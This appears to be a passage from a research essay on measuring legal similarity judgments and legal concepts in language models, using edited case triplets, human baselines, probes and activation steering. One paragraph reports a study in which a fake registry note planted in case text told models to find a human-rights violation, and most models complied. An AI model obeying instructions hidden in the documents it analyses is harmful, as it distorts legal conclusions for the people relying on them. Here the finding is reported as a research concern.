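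Three annotators with legal training also answered the 14 questions for each opinion. Any two of them gave the same answer 69% of the time (kappa = 0.47). Zheng and colleagues kept every annotator's answers, not just the majority answer, and plan to release them, which would let other researchers distinguish a unanimous label from a two-to-one split.

The same information matters for edited triplets. In this invented example, an edit to the anchor should move the choice away from B:

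| | B before the edit | B after the edit | Majority answers | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 90% | 55% | B, then B | −2.0 |
| Model 1 | 98% | 96% | B, then B | −0.7 |
| Model 2 | 90% | 45% | B, then C | −2.4 |

Model 1 matches the lawyers' majority answer both before and after the edit, while Model 2 misses it once. But the edit changed many lawyers' minds, and it shifted Model 2's judgments in much the same way while barely affecting Model 1's.

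### The same triplets for lawyers, lay people and models

A fair comparison would give lawyers in the relevant field, lay people and models the same edited triplets, question and instructions. Instructions can affect people as well as models. Experiments suggest that asking lay people and law students to think "like a judge" makes them more open to information that conflicts with their preferences, so such an instruction should go to all three groups or to none.

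Each person should see only one version of a triplet. Someone who sees the anchor both with and without the refusal will guess what the test is about, whereas a model processes each prompt separately. The researcher then can't count how many people changed their answer, but can compare the share who chose B in each group. With 100 lawyers per version, a fall from 70% to 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 33 points, so a reliable result needs either many lawyers or many triplets. Some participants should get the paraphrase, because people may react to wording too.

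The researcher should report how much the humans agree, since no model can match every lawyer when the lawyers disagree. A model can still agree with lawyers more often than they agree with one another. If 70% of the lawyers choose B, two random lawyers agree 58% of the time ($0.7^2+0.3^2$), but a model that always answers B agrees with a random lawyer 70% of the time. In Zheng and colleagues' study, the best models agreed with the annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with one another, and some of that agreement may likewise come from consistently giving the most common label.

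The researcher can get a better ceiling by splitting the lawyers at random into two halves and measuring how much each edit changes the share of B answers in each half. If the changes typically differ by 10 percentage points between the halves, a model whose change is within 10 points of the lawyers' matches them about as closely as another group of lawyers would. The researcher should calculate this separately for lay people, who may agree with one another but disagree with the lawyers.

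Asking some participants the same question again a few weeks later would show how often a person's answer changes even though the case facts were not edited. Comparing this with how often a model's answer changes when the same prompt is rerun would show whether a single model varies less than a single lawyer.

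## From feature sensitivities to a model's legal concepts

Editing one fact in a case measures how much that fact affects a model's choice. A legal concept such as battery involves several facts together, so researchers must combine these measurements to find out whether a model has anything like that concept. The simplest way is to treat the choice as a weighted checklist of facts.

### A weighted checklist

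Let $m_k(A,B)$ be 1 if the anchor and candidate B match on feature $k$, such as whether the defendant meant to touch the woman, and 0 if they don't. Let $w_k$ be the weight the model gives that feature. The log-odds of choosing B over C are then

$$s=\sum_k w_k\,\bigl[m_k(A,B)-m_k(A,C)\bigr].$$

Suppose a model has invented weights of 1.2 for intent, 0.8 for an express refusal, 0.5 for setting and 0.3 for the kind of injury. In the battery triplet, the anchor matches B on intent and refusal, and C on setting and injury, so $s=1.2+0.8-0.5-0.3=1.2$ and the model chooses B 77% of the time. Editing the facts so that the trainer stumbles makes the anchor match C on intent instead. The first term becomes −1.2, $s$ falls to −1.2, and the share of B answers falls to 23%.

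The edit moved the log-odds by 2.4, twice the weight of intent. A researcher who doesn't know the weights can estimate this one by subtracting the shift under a paraphrase from the shift under the edit, then halving the result. If the edits run in both directions, the regression that Yang and colleagues recommend can combine them by coding the directions as +1 and −1.

Editing a feature shows how much weight the model gives it only if the candidates differ on that feature. Neither the patient in B nor the gym member in C consented to the contact, so the original anchor matches both candidates on the legal element of consent, and the edited anchor matches neither. A model that only counted matching legal elements would therefore not change its choice after the consent edit, although the answer key predicts a move toward C. If a model's choice does move, the model could be using a different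 feature, the express refusal, which only B shares with the original anchor. It could also be combining intent and consent into a conclusion about battery.

Weights from one area of law may not apply in another, and often they shouldn't. A researcher could edit the shopper's intention in a triplet about theft, where it is material, and in one about returning the coat, where it isn't. If a model gave intention the same large weight in both, that would be evidence that it wasn't comparing the cases on legal grounds.

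### Crossing intent with consent

To find out whether the model combines the two elements, the researcher writes four versions of the anchor. The trainer either grips Reed's arm on purpose or stumbles into it, and Reed has either told him not to touch her or asked him to move her arm. These probabilities of choosing B are invented:

| | No consent | Consent | Drop in log-odds due to consent |
|---|---|---|---|
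| **Intent** | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.045 |
| **Accident** | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.288 |

The interaction is the difference between the two drops:

$$\left(\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10}-\ln\frac{0.30}{0.70}\right)-\left(\ln\frac{0.25}{0.75}-\ln\frac{0.20}{0.80}\right)\approx 2.76.$$

An additive checklist gives zero, because it subtracts the same amount for consent whatever the trainer intended. A checklist fitted to the other three numbers would put accident with consent at about 1.6% instead of 20%.

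Battery requires both intent and a lack of consent, so the law predicts an interaction between the two. If the trainer stumbled, Reed has no battery claim, whether or not she consented beforehand. The law therefore favours B in one version and C in the other three.

The calculation uses log-odds because percentages can make features appear to interact when they don't. Under the additive checklist, consent would lower the share of B answers by 60 percentage points after a deliberate grip but by only 23 after a stumble, because the share after a stumble starts at 25% and has less room to fall.

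Random answering can also look like an interaction. If a model picked a letter at random in 40% of its answers, it would choose B at least 20% of the time, and consent would seem to have no effect in the accident case. But such a model couldn't choose B more than 80% of the time, so the 90% in the table rules out this explanation. A further check is to cross intent with an immaterial fact, such as the town, which should produce no interaction.

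With 100 answers to each version, the 95% interval for the interaction would be about 1.7 to 3.8. That would establish the interaction for this triplet only. To draw conclusions about battery in general, the researcher would need to test other anchors, with other kinds of accident and other ways of consenting.

The pairs in *PROSE* nearly provide this test for criminal law, but none of them removes two conditions. Adding a third version to each pair would be enough to look for an interaction in verdicts. For example, self-defence can't change the outcome of a charge that has already failed for lack of intent.

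A zero interaction may be correct. Trade-secret factors favour a side without deciding the case, so a model that simply added them up might fairly approximate how lawyers use them. Whether to expect an interaction therefore depends on the legal rule at issue.

### Wording, topic, severity or legal elements

Word matching can't easily explain an interaction, but most tests will use single edits, and several explanations can fit one result. The table below shows what four explanations predict for the battery triplet. Severity means how badly the woman was hurt. Marsh in C now breaks her hip, so that the candidates differ in severity.

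| Edit to the anchor | Wording | Topic | Severity | Legal elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He took her forearm in his hands and turned it hard to correct the hold" | toward B | none | none | none |
| Reed is learning to use crutches in a hospital, and Olsen is a nurse | slightly toward B | toward B | none | none |
| "She tore a tendon and needed surgery" | none | none | toward C | none |
| Olsen trips and falls against her forearm | slightly toward C | none | none | toward C |

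The first edit borrows a phrase from B and keeps the facts, so it separates wording from the other three explanations. The hospital edit separates topic from severity and legal elements, and the torn tendon edit separates severity from legal elements. The two slight movements come from deleting shared words. The hospital edit removes "gym", which is also in C, and the stumble edit removes "turned it", which is also in B.

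Severity can also mean how badly the defendant behaved. The stumble can't separate the effect of blame from that of intent, because it removes both the intent and much of the blame. A model could plausibly be responding to blame, since Baral concluded that the prompted judge in the Quebec test tracked severity. A more blameworthy accident would separate the two. Suppose Olsen is filming himself on his phone, walks backwards through the weights and crashes into Reed's arm. He is more to blame than if he had tripped over a lace, but he still didn't intend the contact. Compared with the stumble, a model that goes by blame should move back toward B, while one that goes by legal elements should stay with C.

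Few models will fit one column exactly. All four explanations can go into the checklist as weighted features. Comparing their weights is then useful because it could show, for example, that legal elements count three times as much as wording.

A model may also follow an instruction in the case text. Sadhu and colleagues added a fake registry note to human-rights cases, instructing the model to find a violation. Five models returned that verdict in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases. Some of those verdicts would have been the same without the note, but the note still had a much larger effect than changing the treaty article. An edit that happens to read like a finding or an instruction could therefore greatly change a model's output for no legal reason.

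### What the published studies can exclude

The published studies changed different things and measured different answers, so each excludes a different explanation.

| Study | Change | Measure | What the result can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | patient's gender, or wording alone | medical answer | gender as the reason for most changed answers |
| Xiao and colleagues | none | similarity choice | topic alone, since every case is about a loan |
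| Zhang and colleagues | none (generated factor lists) | distinctions between two cases | the wording of a story, since there was no story |
| Baral | one word of a statute | similarity score or rating | word overlap alone, for the judge and the entailment model |
| Sadhu and colleagues | name of a precedent | selected holding | heavy reliance on the name when the excerpt is intact |
| Jambula (FACET) | facts of tort cases | reported factors | reports that ignore the facts, for moderately canonical factors |
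| Chen and colleagues | material facts and misleading text | predicted statutes and sentences | legal elements alone, since misleading text also changed predictions |
| *PROSE* | one condition of a criminal charge | verdict | topic alone, when the verdict changes correctly |
| Braman and Nelson | outcome of a precedent | people's judgment of an analogy | the facts alone, since the outcome changed answers |

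Only two studies in the table measured which cases seem alike, but Xiao and colleagues did not edit the cases, and Braman and Nelson tested people rather than models. So no result in the table rules out the possibility that a model bases its similarity choices on wording.

### Does the structure hold across tasks?

If a model has a stable concept of battery, the same facts should matter whether it picks between two cases, rates how similar they are or lists their features. If they matter in only one format, the experiment shows how the model responds to that format, not that it has a stable concept of battery.

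In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) ran this comparison on 30 everyday things, half tools and half reptiles or amphibians. They derived a similarity map from each of three tasks: listing features, making similarity choices within triplets, and rating the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7. The human maps agreed closely, although they came from different people and the feature lists had been collected years earlier from Dutch speakers in Belgium. The feature map accounted for 96% of the variation in the triplet map and 84% in the rating map. Between the triplet and rating maps, the figure was 72%.

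GPT-3's maps agreed with each other less than people's did. Its ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in its own feature lists and triplets. The lists and triplets agreed more closely, at 72%, compared with 96% for people. Suresh and colleagues suggest that a language model may lack a stable core of concepts behind its answers. Another explanation is that GPT-3 was bad at rating things, since its ratings also matched the human maps much worse than its other answers did. GPT-3 is long obsolete, so the study now matters mainly for its method.

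In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) compared models' triplet choices with their internal activations, the numbers a model computes while reading. They used 2,539 word triplets that people had also judged. For each of 32 small and mid-sized models, they computed which candidate was closer to the anchor in the activations. They also prompted the instruction-tuned models to choose.

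| Model | Activations agree with human majority | Prompted choices agree |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 80% | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80% | 48% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 79% | 70% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 82% |

A typical person agreed with the majority 82% of the time. Even the smallest models' activations came close to that rate, but those models' prompted choices didn't. The activation figures are slightly inflated because they come from whichever layer of the model did best. The two methods can also score equally and still give different answers. If the activations and the prompted choices each disagree with people on 21% of triplets, they could disagree with each other on as many as 42%.

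In a legal test, a result from embeddings may therefore not hold for prompted choices, at least in small models. The largest models in the study had only about nine billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, report more stability. They asked models to name the word for a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", after showing them examples of other descriptions paired with their words. Llama 3 70B named the right word 79.5% of the time with one example and 89.5% with 24. Its internal map of similarities also became more stable, as the map's correlation with the one formed after 120 examples rose from 0.80 with one example to 0.97 with 24. Models whose maps resembled Llama's tended to do better on other language and reasoning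 tasks.

These results don't contradict those of Suresh and colleagues, who changed the task as well as the examples. Xu and colleagues also caution that models don't necessarily use these representations when they generate text. All three studies concern words, mostly for concrete things, whereas a legal case is a story whose deciding fact may take up one sentence.

A legal version could use the four battery anchors. The researcher would ask the model to choose between B and C, rate each candidate's similarity to the anchor, and list the claims Reed can bring, all on the same named issue. The interaction between intent and consent should appear in all three. If it appeared in the list of claims but not in the choices, the model could apply the battery rule when asked but didn't use it to compare cases.

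### Trade-secret factors inside a model

Researchers can also look inside a model for legal concepts. In October 2026, Zhang and Ashley searched three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B, for all 26 trade-secret factors. Language models wrote and labelled short passages, 6,992 that express a factor and 901 that express none. People checked 220 of the labels and agreed with 217.

Zhang and Ashley then trained a probe for each factor, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations alone whether a passage contains the factor. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a passage with the factor above one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On new passages, the probes scored at least 0.998 for every factor in every model.

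However, a classifier that saw only the words and word pairs of each passage was also nearly perfect. The printed examples suggest why. Three of the four passages about a plaintiff who took no security measures contain the phrase "on a shared drive with no access controls". Anyone could learn to spot that phrase without knowing what it means for a trade secret. *Beyond Decodability* describes the same problem in grammar, where a probe that seems to detect nouns and verbs may only be recognising particular words. The legal probe results therefore don't show whether the model represents the factor or just the words usually used to describe it.

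As a remedy, Zhang and Ashley propose minimal pairs, using passages that change the legal facts while keeping the wording. For example, somebody other than the plaintiff could take the security measures. A probe for legal factors should respond to that change, while a vocabulary detector should not.

They also broke the activations down into thousands of narrower features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes each activation as a combination of a few features. The best single feature for each factor scored about 0.95 on average at the middle layer they sampled, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for five features chosen at random. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was best for both F16 (the information could be reverse-engineered) and F25 (the defendant did reverse-engineer it). These factors differ considerably in law, and the feature may only be detecting their shared topic. The scores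 wouldn't show this, because F16 passages make up only roughly 3.5% of the passages without F25, so a feature that couldn't tell the two factors apart would score only about 0.02 lower.

### Readable information may go unused

Even if the probes detect legal factors, the model's choice may not depend on them. A probe could presumably also read the month of the incident from the activations, but that would not show that the month decides which case is closer. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) makes the general point that a high probe score shows only that information is available. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, some of this information may be left over from earlier processing and never used again.

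To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change its activations and see whether the answer changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality* with Gemma-2-9B, which was instructed to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They listed the features that a truth probe relied on most and those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Only 22 of the top 200 were on both lists. Removing features on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

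The contrast is partly a result of selection, because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features for their influence on the answer. It also shrank, to 12.2% against 8.5%, when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. But the features that mattered only to the probe changed its reading more than the shared features did, while changing fewer answers. We would expect this if much of the information the probe can read does not affect the model's answers.

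*PROSE* includes a similar experiment on criminal charges. The researchers compared Qwen3-8B's activations for the two versions of each case and averaged the difference over pairs that the model had judged correctly. They then added this difference to the model's activations for cases in which it had wrongly considered the charge established. A strong enough push corrected the model's judgment in 71% to 83% of these cases, depending on the kind of legal condition. Random pushes had smaller and less stable effects.

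So the activations contain something that affects verdicts. But the same push also weakened the guilty verdict in the matching cases where the facts did support the charge. And a single push derived from all three kinds of condition worked nearly as well as separate ones, correcting 71% to 77%. Both results suggest that part of the signal is a general leaning toward acquittal rather than anything tied to a particular legal element.

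The same method would work on the Harlow triplet. The researcher would suppress the feature for the nondisclosure agreement while the model reads the unedited anchor. If the model's choice moves toward Precedent Q, as it should when the agreement is deleted from the text, that choice depends on the feature. If only the text edit moves the choice, the feature is readable but the model relies on something else.

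### Is there a similarity to measure?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in the 1970s that calling two things similar means almost nothing until you say in what respect. At an airport, an onlooker may group suitcases by colour, the pilot by weight and their owners by destination. If Goodman is right, there is no single true similarity between cases, so a model's weights can't show that the model has found it.

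The word triplets have this problem because, as Linhardt and colleagues note, the task doesn't specify a type of similarity. When asked whether "rat" or "meow" is closer to "cat", most people chose "meow", while every model without instruction tuning chose "rat", and neither answer is a mistake. Weights estimated from the lending triplets would likewise reflect the purpose a model adopts by default.

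Goodman's argument suggests another test, in which the researcher keeps all three battery cases the same and edits only the question. B is closer to Reed's case if the question is what she can sue for, while C is closer if the question is which file a gym's insurer should put her case in. A model that uses the purpose of the comparison should weight intent heavily for the first question and setting heavily for the second. If the weights stay the same, the model is applying one all-purpose measure of similarity to both questions, and its agreement with the law on the first is probably luck.

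### Is sensitivity enough for a concept?

A model could respond to every edit in the answer key without having a concept of battery, just as a shop's door alarm responds to an unpaid coat without having a concept of theft.

Theories differ on what more a concept requires. According to conceptual role semantics, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts and its role in thinking. Xu and colleagues argue that their results support this view of meaning in language models. The theory suits legal concepts fairly well, since much of what lawyers mean by battery lies in its links to intent, consent, harm and the remedies a court can order. It also gives researchers something to test, because each link predicts the effect of an edit.

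For example, consent given under duress doesn't count. Suppose the anchor reads, "He said he would not let her leave until he had moved her arm, so she agreed." The word "agreed" suggests consent, so a model that associates such words with harmless contact should move toward C, while a model that connects consent with duress should stay with B. The shop alarm has no such connection between concepts, because it responds the same way to a thief and to a customer whose cashier forgot to remove the tag.

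Other theories require more for a model to have a concept. Some critics hold that a system trained only on text learns statistical associations between words, not concepts grounded in physical and social life. Someone who thinks that understanding consent requires having been touched against one's will could accept all these results and still deny that the model has the concept. That disagreement doesn't affect what we can predict from the edits about the model's next choice.
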